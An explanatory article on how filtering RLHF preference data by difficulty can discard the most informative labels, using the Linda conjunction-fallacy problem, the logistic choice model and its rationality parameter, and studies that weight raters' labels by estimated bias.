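# When filtering training data by difficulty discards the most useful supervision

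## Hard situations, labels and the ways of filtering them

Data filtering means removing examples from a training set, or giving them less weight, before or during training. Developers of language models often filter by difficulty, dropping examples that mislead labelers, examples on which labelers disagree, and examples that the model cannot yet handle. Mistakes tend to be more common in these examples, so the remaining data are often cleaner. But filtering also discards the correct labels that some people gave to the hard examples.

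One example is the Linda problem, a puzzle from the psychology of judgment. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda, a fictitious 31-year-old woman who was single, outspoken and bright, had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates which of two statements was more probable: (A) that Linda works as a bank teller, or (B) that she works as a bank teller and also takes part in the feminist movement. B cannot be more probable than A, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students picked B.

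Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken A to mean "a bank teller and not a feminist", which would make B a sensible answer. They had a new group rate both statements on a nine-point scale, which gives nobody a reason to read A that way, and 82% still rated B higher. When they asked people which statement they would bet on, without using the word "probable", 56% chose B. Statistical training helped more. Of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues again found the effect for Linda, but probably not for a second character called James.

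The Linda puzzle can serve as training data, with its description and question as the prompt and statements A and B as two candidate answers. A *labeler*, either a person or a model, marks one answer as better, which produces a *preference pair*. The *situation* is what the labeler sees before deciding, and the *choice* is the resulting label. The *learner* is the model that trains on that label. The puzzle is a *trap*, meaning a situation that systematically pulls labelers towards one wrong choice.

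If 100 people label this pair in the proportions that Tversky and Kahneman observed, the dataset gains 85 labels for B and 15 for A. Keeping all 100 teaches the learner the fallacy. Discarding all 100 avoids that but loses the 15 correct labels. Keeping only the 15 would be best, if anyone could pick them out. The claim at issue is that those 15 can be more useful than ordinary labels, because they record sound judgment where judgment usually fails, and that filtering by difficulty therefore discards some of the best supervision. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of this claim for raters with cognitive biases. The opposing view is that hard examples are mostly error or wasted effort, that nobody can reliably sort their good labels from their bad ones, and that a learner does better without these examples.

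### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses preference pairs as training data. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies in advance what the system should maximize. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as an approach in which a human sets the objective and refines it during training.

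Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure for language models in three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect preference pairs and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they have the first model generate answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the first model towards answers that score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and tunes the language model directly on the pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists experts, other AI systems and automatic verifiers as alternatives to ordinary raters for producing the labels.

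The plainest reason to filter preference pairs is that their flaws can end up in the tuned model. Lambert names several rater habits that carry over this way, including a preference for long answers and for answers that flatter the user. Cost is another reason. A smaller contract for human preference data runs to about $500,000, the data arrive in weekly batches, and buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Computing time also costs money, and an example the model learns nothing from uses as much of it as a useful one. In long reinforcement-learning runs, developers also screen or reorder problems to keep training stable.

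### The choice model and β

To get from choices to scores, a reward model needs an assumption about how labelers choose. The standard one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two answers' true values to the labeler, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the difference in value matters, so adding the same amount to both values changes nothing. The *rationality parameter* β measures how reliably choices follow that difference. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which uses simulated human teachers to test learning algorithms, describes the extremes. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the teacher always picks the better answer. Between these extremes, if two answers differ in value by 1, the labeler picks the better one 62% of the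 time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

Training reverses the calculation. The developer fixes β, usually at 1 for every pair, and adjusts the reward model's scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible. Each pair contributes a loss of −log σ(β(r(chosen) − r(rejected))), which is large when the model scores the rejected answer higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

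In this formula, the better answer wins at least half the time as long as β is zero or more, so a labeler can be unreliable but can't be wrong more often than right. In the Linda example, if A is truly the better answer, no such β can produce a vote of 85 to 15 for B. A reward model trained on those 100 labels alone with β = 1 therefore fits the labels correctly but wrongly scores B above A, by ln(85/15), or about 1.73.

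### Five sources of difficulty

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) found in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* that methods for detecting hard examples have no agreed definition of "hard", and that methods which appear to measure the same thing often measure different things. For feedback data, it helps to distinguish five sources of difficulty.

In a *close call*, the two answers are nearly equal in value, so β(r(A) − r(B)) is close to zero and labels split about evenly even when labelers are careful. A wrong label does little harm because the worse answer is almost as good as the better one. Lee and colleagues let their simulated teachers declare a tie in such cases.

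A random error is a slip in which a labeler who can recognize the better answer marks the other one. It can happen on easy and hard pairs alike. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) attributes this kind of noise to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes, most of which a project can find and fix. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise treats noisy labels and barely distinguishable answers as separate problems. Adding labelers works well against slips. If each labeler errs independently 10% of the time, the rate Lee and colleagues use in their simulations, the majority of three is right 97% of the time.

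When a question is a trap that leads most people to the wrong answer, adding labelers makes the majority label more likely to be wrong. If 85% of people choose wrongly, the majority of three is wrong 94% of the time and the majority of five 97%. The errors share a cause, so they don't cancel out, and the wrong label looks like a confident consensus.

Some questions have no single right answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer ran to 356 words and the other to 53. Annotators disagreed about which was better because they wanted different amounts of detail, and none of them made a mistake. Votes on such a question can split just as they would between two answers that annotators find about equally good. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise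 human preferences* (2023) shows how two labelers with strong and opposite preferences produce a choice rate near 50%, although neither thinks the options are close.

Last, a task may be too hard for the model being trained. A model may get a competition maths problem wrong on every attempt, even though a program can instantly check its answers against the answer key. The *pass rate* is the share of a model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct. At a pass rate of 0% or 100%, all attempts earn the same score, so reinforcement learning, which favors better attempts over worse ones, has no difference in scores to learn from.

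This last kind of difficulty is difficulty for the learner, which can differ completely from difficulty for the labeler. The Linda problem is hard for people, yet the correct label may be simple to learn once somebody has supplied it. A photograph of a common object from an odd angle is easy for a person to label but hard for a model that has seen few such pictures. Seedat and colleagues call such examples atypical, meaning rare but valid, and separate them from mislabeled examples and from outliers that do not belong in the dataset. They argue that outliers may deserve removal, but that a developer might want to collect more of the atypical examples. A single "hardness" score can fail to distinguish among the three.

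### Three kinds of filter

*Situation-based filtering* removes or downweights feedback by features of the situation, regardless of what the labeler chose. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that raters graded their preference for the winning answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better, and that it trained only on pairs with the top two grades. The grade comes from the rater, but the rule ignores which answer won and uses the grade to measure how close the pair was. Pass rate can similarly measure how difficult a problem is for the learner. Lambert reports that many developers sample several attempts at each problem, such as 16, and keep only the problems with a pass rate between 20% and 80%.

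A filter for close calls would probably miss the Linda problem. Tversky and Kahneman's raters gave B an average of 5.6 on the nine-point scale and A only 3.5, so people who fall for the trap do not seem to see it as a close call. To catch a trap from the situation alone, a filter would have to detect the kind of question people get wrong, and it would then discard all 100 labels.

*Choice-based filtering* removes or downweights feedback based on an estimate of whether the choice itself was sound. The estimate comes from a *judge*, a person or model that sees both the situation and the label. Horter and colleagues, for example, use a language model as the judge and lower β for labels the model rates as probably biased. On the Linda pair, a good judge would rate the 15 labels for A as sound and the 85 for B as unsound.

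A perfect judge would make the labelers redundant, since the developer could simply ask it for the right answer. If the judge is often but not always right, its verdict and the human's choice are two separate pieces of evidence. Suppose it is correct about any given label with probability q, and the developer deletes every label it rejects. On average, 15q of the 15 correct labels and 85(1 − q) of the 85 wrong ones survive. The correct labels outnumber the wrong ones only if q is above 85%, which is the share of labelers who fell into the trap. The more labelers the trap fools, the more accurate the judge has to be. A judge that shares the human bias would keep the 85 wrong labels and delete the correct ones.

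*Loss-based filtering* removes examples whose given label has a low probability under a trained model. It needs no separate judge, and it depends on both the situation and the choice. Small-Loss, one of the methods Seedat and colleagues list, scores examples this way and treats a small loss as a sign of a clean label. This is sound when errors are random, because a model that has learned the general pattern gives a stray wrong label a high loss. In a trap, however, the general pattern is itself wrong. A reward model fitted to the 100 Linda labels gives each label for B a loss of −ln 0.85, or 0.16, and each label for A a loss of −ln 0.15, or 1.90, so the filter would delete the correct labels first. It would delete the wrong ones first only if the model had already learned from other data that a conjunction cannot be more probable than one of its parts.

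### Deleting and downweighting

Any of these filters can either delete an example or reduce its weight in the loss, and the results can differ. Suppose a developer recognizes Linda as a trap and multiplies the loss on all 100 labels by 0.1. The labels for B now have a total weight of 8.5 and those for A have 1.5, so B still has 85% of the total. The pair influences the learner less than other pairs do, but it still pushes the learner toward the same wrong answer. Deleting the pair at least leaves the learner with what it learns from other data.

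If a perfect judge applies the factor of 0.1 only to the wrong choices, B keeps a weight of 8.5, A keeps its full 15, and the reward model comes to prefer A with a probability of 64%. Lowering β for a single label works similarly. When the two answers have equal scores, the label's pull on the gap between them is β/2, so a label with β = 0.1 pulls a tenth as hard as one with β = 1, and a label with β = 0 has no effect.

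Downweighting is more cautious than deletion when the judge wrongly rejects a correct label, because the label keeps some influence. But rejected wrong labels also keep some influence, and in a strong trap there are many more of them. If rejected Linda labels were given a weight of 0.1 instead of being deleted, the judge would need to be right about 93% of the time, up from 85%, for the labels choosing A to outweigh the wrong ones.

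## How much one choice in a hard situation can teach

A choice is evidence about what the labeler values, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose a developer starts out thinking a labeler is equally likely to value a sound answer, S, or a tempting one, T. In an ordinary situation, a labeler who values S picks S 90% of the time, and a labeler who values T picks S by mistake 10% of the time. In a trap, T is so tempting that even a labeler who values S picks S only 25% of the time, and a labeler who values T picks S 1% of the time.

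Each choice multiplies the odds that the labeler values S rather than T by the probability of that choice if the labeler values S, divided by its probability if the labeler values T. Choosing S multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the ordinary situation and by 0.25/0.01 = 25 in the trap. Choosing S in the trap therefore raises the developer's confidence that the labeler values S from 50% to 96%. Choosing T in the trap multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.99, or 0.76, and lowers that confidence only from 50% to 43%, because most labelers pick T there whatever they value. The last column below gives the resulting drop in the developer's uncertainty, where a drop of 1 bit would remove all of it.

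| Situation and choice | Share of labels there | Odds multiplied by | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, S | 50% | 9 | 0.53 bits |
| Ordinary, T | 50% | 1/9 | 0.53 bits |
| Trap, S | 13% | 25 | 0.76 bits |
| Trap, T | 87% | 0.76 | 0.01 bits |

A label from the trap carries about 0.11 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for an ordinary label, but the most informative single label comes from the trap.

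The relevant figure depends on when the developer decides. Before anyone has labeled anything, only the average matters, and one ordinary question is worth nearly five traps. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) have a simulated robot choose its questions by this average, the expected information gain. A filter acts after the choices are known, when discarding 100 labels from the trap means losing 87 that were nearly worthless and 13 that were each worth more than an ordinary label. Horter and colleagues have such choices in mind when they write of "high-value signals". The comparison also assumes that both situations provide information about the same value. If a value affects choices only under temptation, ordinary labels can't replace the ones from the trap.

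A surprising choice is strong evidence only if accidents are even rarer. The factor of 25 assumes that labelers who value T pick S only 1% of the time. If they are careless and pick S 5% of the time, the factor falls to 0.25/0.05 = 5, below the 9 in the ordinary situation. The two situations are equally informative when that rate is about 2.8%. If all labelers slip 10% of the time, the factor is 2.8 in the trap and 4.6 in the ordinary situation.

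This matters less when the question has a right answer that does not depend on the labeler. If 10 of the 100 people who label the Linda pair click at random, about 5 of the 15 labels for A, the right answer, are lucky guesses. Those 5 are weak evidence that anyone understood the puzzle, but they train the reward model towards the right answer just as much as the other 10 do.

### What a close call can teach

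In a close call, nothing tempts labelers toward one option over the other. Fisher information is the standard measure of how much can be learned from a label. The more of it the labels provide, the smaller the error a good estimate can have.

Suppose one answer has d more units of some feature, such as detail, than the other, and each unit is worth θ to the labeler. The logistic choice model then gives the more detailed answer a probability of p = σ(βθd). Let y be 1 if the labeler picks the more detailed answer and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the label is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), and its slope with respect to θ is βd(y − p). Fisher information is the average square of that slope. Since y − p has variance p(1 − p), the result is

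I(θ) = β²d²p(1 − p),

or β²p(1 − p) per unit of squared feature difference. With β = 1, that is 0.25 for a 50:50 comparison, 0.09 for a 90:10 one and 0.01 for a 99:1 one. A clean label on a close call therefore teaches as much as nearly three labels on a 90:10 pair, or 25 on a 99:1 pair. *Reviving The Classics* (2025), which applies the theory of experimental design to reward models, recommends comparisons whose probabilities are not too near 0 or 1. A filter that keeps only clear preferences, like Meta's for Llama 3, does the reverse.

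The factor d² limits this argument. A choice between two nearly identical answers is also close, but d is near zero, so the label provides almost no information. The valuable close calls are between very different answers whose advantages balance, such as a curt answer with every fact right and a patient one with a small error. Labels on these pairs show how much of one quality a labeler would give up for another. If θ is the only unknown, advantages can't balance this way, because p gets near 50% only when d is small. The formula then peaks where the better answer wins about 92% of the time.

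Noise limits the argument too. Suppose labelers flip 20% of their labels at random. They then pick the more detailed answer with probability q = 0.2 + 0.6p, and the information per unit of squared feature difference becomes 0.36β²p²(1 − p)²/(q(1 − q)). At 50:50, with β = 1, this equals 0.09, the same as for a clean 90:10 comparison. If labelers flip more than 20% of labels on close calls and none on clear pairs, the clear pairs give more information. If they flip 20% on all pairs, the 90:10 pair drops to 0.015, and the close call still gives six times as much information. Noise is therefore a reason to drop close calls only if it is concentrated in them.

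### Differences that labelers fail to notice

A 50:50 split has another possible cause. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", where one answer is much better but few labelers spot the reason. A fluent answer with a subtle error can produce such a split. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer are

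η + βΔ.

Δ is the difference in value that the labeler would see after careful thought, and β, which varies from question to question, measures how much attention the labeler gives that difference. η is a default pull unrelated to the difference, such as a liking for a familiar format. In the trap above, the probabilities of 25% and 1% correspond to a default of 2.85 towards T and an attended difference of 1.75 in either direction. The ordinary situation has no default and an attended difference of 2.2. The trap's labelers are therefore only a little less attentive to what they value, and their choices differ mainly because the default outweighs it.

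If β is zero and there is no default, labels are coin flips, which are as unpredictable as labels can be and carry no information about which answer is better. Xing derives the same β²p(1 − p) as above, but β is now specific to the question, so a 50:50 split no longer identifies an informative comparison. The number of labels needed rises quickly as attention falls. To tell which of two answers is better with at most a 10% chance of error, a learner needs at least 64 labels if βΔ is 0.2, and at least 256 if it is 0.1. It is then better to collect fewer labels from people who have the time or the tools to find the difference than to collect more labels on the same badly presented question.

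Uneven attention can also make a reward model rank answers wrongly even when most labelers prefer the better answer in every pair. In an example from Xing, answers A, B and C are truly worth 2, 1 and 0. Labelers prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. The standard reward model must fit all three percentages using one score per answer, and it ranks B above A. Filtering for clear preferences would not fix this, because it would keep the B–C pair and discard both pairs that contain A, the best answer.

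Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. If one score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any circle of chatbots would sum to zero, apart from sampling noise. In 15,001 decisive votes on 32 chatbots, the share of the pattern that no set of scores can fit was 4.2%, while noise alone would give 2.5% on average. The excess is real but small. Uneven attention could explain it, but so could pooling votes from different people and prompts.

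### Selecting situations and selecting choices

A filter that looks only at the situation doesn't change the probability of each choice in the situations that remain. If labelers pick S 90% of the time in ordinary situations, they still do so after the developer removes every trap. Dropping situations doesn't necessarily bias what the learner infers about the rest, but it reduces *coverage*, because the learner has to guess about the missing kind of situation, and *precision*, because fewer labels remain.

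Filtering need not distort the preferences a reward model learns, but this depends on the model having the right form and the filter ignoring the labelers' choices. In Xing's three-answer example, the model has the wrong form, and the fitted scores shift with the mix of pairs in the data, so removing some pairs changes what the model predicts for others. For the second condition, suppose three labelers judge each pair and the developer keeps only the pairs on which they agree. This filter depends on their choices, even though it appears to select clear situations. If labelers prefer A over B 70% of the time, all three pick A with probability 34.3% and all three pick B with probability 2.7%. A therefore wins in 93% of the remaining pairs, and the reward model learns a preference three times as strong, measured in log-odds, as the labelers have.

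Economists know the general problem from wage data. Researchers observe wages only for people who work, and people are more likely to take a job when the wage offered is high, so a regression on workers alone can misjudge what wages non-workers could get. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this as an omitted variable problem. The regression leaves out the average of the unexplained part of the wage among people who entered the sample, and that average varies with their characteristics. Heckman's remedy, which he applied to women's labor supply, is to estimate the missing term from a model of who enters the sample and then include it in an ordinary regression. Statisticians who work on missing data similarly distinguish gaps that depend only on observed data from gaps that depend on the missing value itself.

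Choice-based filtering selects on the outcome. In the extreme case, the filter deletes every T, so every remaining label is an S whether the labelers value S or T. The probability of seeing S is then 1 under both hypotheses, so a label that multiplied the odds by 25 before filtering now multiplies them by 1 and gives no evidence about what the labelers value. Even in an ordinary situation where 90 of 100 labelers prefer T, the dataset would contain only the ten S labels. A reward model trained on it would rank S first because of the filter, even though most labelers prefer T.

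That may be what the developer wants. In the Linda problem, the rules of probability determine the right answer, so the developer doesn't need to learn it from a vote. But on a question of taste, the same filter would replace the labelers' preference with the judge's. Counting the deleted labels recovers some of the lost information, because 25 surviving labels out of 100 in the trap suggest that the labelers value S, while 1 out of 100 suggests that they value T. A learner that sees only the surviving labels can't tell these two groups apart.

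### Labelers whose errors carry information

Keeping all the labels also has a drawback, because a learner can draw the right conclusion from a trap only if it correctly models how the trap works. Suppose people who value S give four labels, one for S and three for T, as expected from the 25% rate. A learner with the right probabilities multiplies the odds in favor of S by 25 × 0.76³, or about 11. A learner that treats the trap as an ordinary situation multiplies those odds by 9 × (1/9)³, or 1/81, which strongly favors T, so it would do better without the data.

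Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found both effects in simulations where a learner watched simulated humans act in small artificial worlds and tried to infer what each one wanted. The researchers simulated eight kinds of departure from perfect planning, including short-sightedness, optimism about chance events, an illusion of control and the random errors of the logistic model. They used 20 randomly generated worlds with 64 possible sets of goals each, and the learner observed up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian calculation. When the learner knew the human's bias, it learned more from the biased human than from a perfectly rational one at some setting of every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses.

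A rational planner may behave the same way whatever its goals are, so its choices may reveal little about them. In one grid world, a rational human always walks around a hole to reach a large reward. A short-sighted human stops at a smaller reward nearby if it is worth anything, so the route shows whether the smaller reward has value. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in every case, and the learner gained only 0.004 of the 1.39 nats of information needed to identify the goals. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when speed mattered enough and merged otherwise, so the learner gained 0.70 nats.

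Random errors help for a related reason. When a labeler errs more often on close pairs, the error rate shows how much better one answer is than the other. If the labeler always picked the better answer, the choices would show only which one is better. Chan and colleagues prove that in some two-option cases, perfectly rational choices carry no information about the chooser's goals, while choices that follow the logistic model identify them completely.

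When the learner wrongly assumed that every human made only random errors, its conclusions could be worse than its starting beliefs. In the grid world, the short-sighted human walks to the nearby reward without taking the distant one into account, and such a learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better. An approximate model of the human was often enough to avoid this. The learner usually did better than it did assuming random errors if it was given the kind of bias but not its strength, or if it assumed one form of short-sightedness when the human had another.

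These simulations support modeling hard situations instead of deleting them, but they don't show that traps are good places to collect labels. The helpful biases made behavior depend more on what the human wanted, while the trap makes behavior depend less on it, since 87% of the trap's labels are T. The simulated humans also gave whole sequences of actions rather than single preferences, and their biases came from formulas that the researchers could give the learner.

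### Telling a bias from a preference

With real labelers, someone has to identify the bias first. If most people choose T, they may value S but fall for a trap, or they may actually value T. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behavior is enough to tell such explanations apart without further assumptions. For any behavior and any set of goals, some decision procedure, however odd, turns those goals into that behavior. Xing proves a corresponding result for comparisons, showing that whatever values one proposes for the answers, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed votes exactly.

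Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior makes the problem worse. The simplest explanations include a perfectly rational person who wants exactly what they did, a perfectly anti-rational person who wants the opposite, and a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. A realistic account of human goals and biases is more complicated, since it has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. Reaching that account requires a *normative assumption*, a belief about what people value or what counts as a mistake that does not come from observing behavior. Probability theory supplies one in the Linda problem, but nothing comparable does for the choice between a long and a short answer about necklaces.

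In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a learner can infer a biased demonstrator's goals under modest assumptions. They simulated demonstrators with several biases on grid-world tasks and trained a neural network to imitate how each one plans. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on similar tasks, and that either the demonstrator is close to optimal or the learner is given the true goals for some tasks. They scored the learner by the reward it obtained when acting on the goals it had inferred, as a percentage of the maximum. With known goals on some tasks, the learner averaged 89.5%, against 79.7% for a network that assumed random errors and 67.0% for one that assumed no errors. When the researchers dropped the assumption of near-optimality and supplied no known goals, the score fell to about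 zero.

The network itself limited performance. Given a perfectly rational demonstrator, a learner with an exact planning formula reached 98.1%, while the learned planners reached only about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the gain from learning the bias. But the exact formula was also fragile, averaging 71.9% over all the demonstrators.

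*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a mistaken model of the labeler matters. Its first theorem shows that an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred values, but the proof relies on an adversary who alters the human's behavior at exactly the points in the dataset. The second theorem assumes, roughly, that raising the value of an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. Under that assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most a constant times the model's average error.

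The trap has that smoothness, since labelers who value S choose S more often than labelers who value T do. Because the bound uses an average, a few rare traps add little to it. Where traps are common, however, the bound guarantees little, because a model that predicts 90% when the actual figure is 25% has a large error. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the learner's model of the players from near-perfect play towards their real behavior, the inferred goals became steadily more accurate.

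A simpler approach keeps the logistic model and fits only β. Ghosal and colleagues fitted it using calibration tasks, where they told people what goal to pursue and measured how reliably their choices served it. The fitted β improved on the default of 1 for short-sighted simulated humans but not for over-optimistic ones, whose behavior no β could match well. In a study with seven people, fitting β helped with demonstrations given through an awkward interface but made little difference for comparisons, which people found easy.

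They also found that setting β too high does more harm than setting it too low. Suppose a labeler picks an answer worth 2 less than the alternative. Under the true values, that choice has a probability of 12% at β = 1 but only 0.25% at β = 3, so a learner that assumes β = 3 almost rules out the truth after one mistake. If β is set too low for a reliable labeler, the true values still fit the choices as well as any others, and the learner is only less confident than it could be. This is a reason for a developer who suspects a trap but can't model it to give its labels less weight, although the learner will then also learn less from the few sound choices among them.

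## Raters pulled by cognitive biases: weighting by situation or by choice

A developer who doubts some labels can lower β for every label on a difficult question or only for the choices that look unsound, and researchers have tried both approaches.

### Reliability that depends on the question

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, made β depend on the two items being compared. Their four teachers are programs that compare short clips of a simulated body, either a cart balancing a pole or a two-legged walker. Each teacher has a high β for one region of behavior and a low β elsewhere, much as a person trained to judge summaries of news articles may be worse at judging summaries of forum posts. The walker's average reward over five runs was 259 when the learning algorithm sent each comparison to a random teacher, and 890 when it chose the teacher with the highest β for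 it. On the pole task, the reward rose from 396 to 756, with wide variation between runs.

Some comparisons lay outside every teacher's expertise. To avoid them, Daniels-Koch and Freedman chose pairs of similar clips, which were more likely to fall within one teacher's region. This filters by situation before any labeling. The walker's reward rose further, to 950, but the pole's fell to 580. They suggest that the similar pairs may have been uninformative, which fits the formula for Fisher information, where a small difference between the options provides little information. When they chose similar pairs on which several reward models disagreed, the pole's reward rose to 794. With five runs and standard deviations of about 200 to 330, these differences in the pole's reward could be due to chance.

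Matching teachers to questions had the larger effect, and it offers a way to keep a hard question without accepting bad labels for it. But the algorithm knew every teacher's true β, which no developer knows for real people. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a coarser version of this information that a developer could estimate from past labels. They sort prompts into categories, such as law, mathematics and economics, and give each teacher one β per category. Their algorithm then picks prompts and teachers together to estimate the reward model's parameters as precisely as possible.

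Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) show in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a less reliable teacher is sometimes the better one to ask, because occasional mistakes reveal how close two options are in value. They also prove that a learner who knows each teacher's β will eventually find the true values from random questions, as long as every β is positive and finite, so unreliable labels of this kind only slow learning down.

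Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) apply the idea to language models in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*. They observe that reward models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness, which they attribute to annotators' knowledge gaps, limited resources and cognitive biases. One existing remedy is to ask annotators only questions they can easily answer. Singhal and colleagues instead keep the unreliable feedback and adjust the choice model according to how closely they expect the feedback to match the annotator's true values. According to Horter and colleagues, such methods estimate the difficulty of the annotation setting from signals such as clicks and time spent, or from a model's prediction. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models gave more weight to factual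 correctness than reward models from existing methods.

All these methods treat difficulty as noise. With a positive β, a labeler's accuracy on a hard question is close to chance at worst, so it makes sense to give every label on that question less weight. A trap question needs a different response because most of its labels are wrong.

### How β changes training

Write Δ for the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The loss on a single label is −ln σ(βΔ), and its slope with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). Training moves against the slope, so each label pushes the two scores apart, in favor of the chosen answer, with a pull of

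βσ(−βΔ).

The β in front scales the pull, and the β inside σ controls how quickly the pull fades once the model agrees with the label. At equal scores the pull is β/2. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher, the pull is 0.057 at β = 0.1 and 0.953 at β = 1, so the low β protects the model even better than it does at equal scores. But if the model scores the chosen answer 3 points higher, the pulls are nearly the same, 0.043 and 0.047, and at 5 points the label with β = 0.1 pulls over five times as hard as the one with β = 1. A low β therefore weakens a wrong label mainly while other evidence contradicts it, whereas multiplying the loss by 0.1 would cut the pull to a tenth in every case.

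Lowering β for all labels on a pair increases the score gap that minimizes the loss. If three labelers prefer the wrong answer and one prefers the right answer, the loss is smallest when the model gives the wrong answer a 75% chance of winning. That requires a score gap of (ln 3)/β in the wrong answer's favor, which is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1. Training takes longer to reach the larger gap, but it still teaches the model to favor the wrong answer.

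### A weight for each choice

Horter and colleagues let β depend on what the labeler chose. They tested this on two datasets of questions designed to elicit cognitive biases. BRU, built with a psychologist and a medical data expert, has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, including the conjunction fallacy of the Linda problem, the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. CogBias has 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. The researchers excluded stereotyping, which they regard as a social bias, leaving 29 biases and 29,000 cases.

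The researchers reduced each question to two answers, a sound one and one that the bias would produce. For BRU, the sound answer was the correct answer included in the dataset, and a language model picked the answer that best matched the bias. For CogBias, they used the least and most biased options by the dataset's own measure. They then generated four labels for each question, three for the biased answer and one for the sound answer, instead of having people label the pairs.

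A judge model then estimated D_f, the probability that bias had influenced a given choice. The judge was ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking for BRU and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model that the researchers could run themselves, for CogBias. The Mistral judge compared both answers, in both orders, and picked the more biased one. The researchers checked it on 20 annotated examples of each bias and reversed its scores for the biases on which it was wrong more often than right.

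They turned D_f into a value of β with the formula

β = σ(k(θ − D_f)),

in which θ is the score at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. They chose both numbers for CogBias by searching for the values that worked best on validation data, and arrived at k = 30 and θ = 0.40. A choice with D_f = 0.2 then gets β = σ(6), or 0.998, and a choice with D_f = 0.6 gets β = σ(−6), or 0.0025. The last column below shows the pull on the reward model when the two answers have equal scores.

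| Judge's score D_f | β | Pull of the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 0.3 | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

The formula almost eliminates the influence of labels with high scores. Three biased labels with a score of 0.6 have a combined influence of 0.0037, while one sound label with a score of 0.2 has over 130 times as much. A reward model that fits these four labels exactly scores the sound answer 5.6 points higher than the biased one. With β fixed at 1, it would score the biased answer 1.1 points higher.

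Horter and colleagues give a medical example of why it helps to consider the rater's choice as well as the situation. A patient with heart failure arrives with chest pain, and the doctor considers only the asthma already noted on the chart. Nothing about the case suggests it is likely to mislead, so a filter that looks only at the situation would keep the doctor's label. A judge that reads the answer can notice that the doctor stopped at the first diagnosis.

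### What the training did

The researchers trained a reward model on the weighted labels and used it to tune Mistral-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. The tuned model gave the sound answer on 67.6% of 2,900 CogBias test questions, compared with 42.4% for the untuned model. Models tuned on the same labels with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or drawn at random for each question, gave the sound answer about 1.8% of the time.

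On BRU, weighting by choice scored 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for a fixed or random β. The untuned model scored 8.3 points lower than the weighted one, but with 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant. A second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% on CogBias. The tuning had little effect on other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the Mistral model's score fell by half a point, which was not significant.

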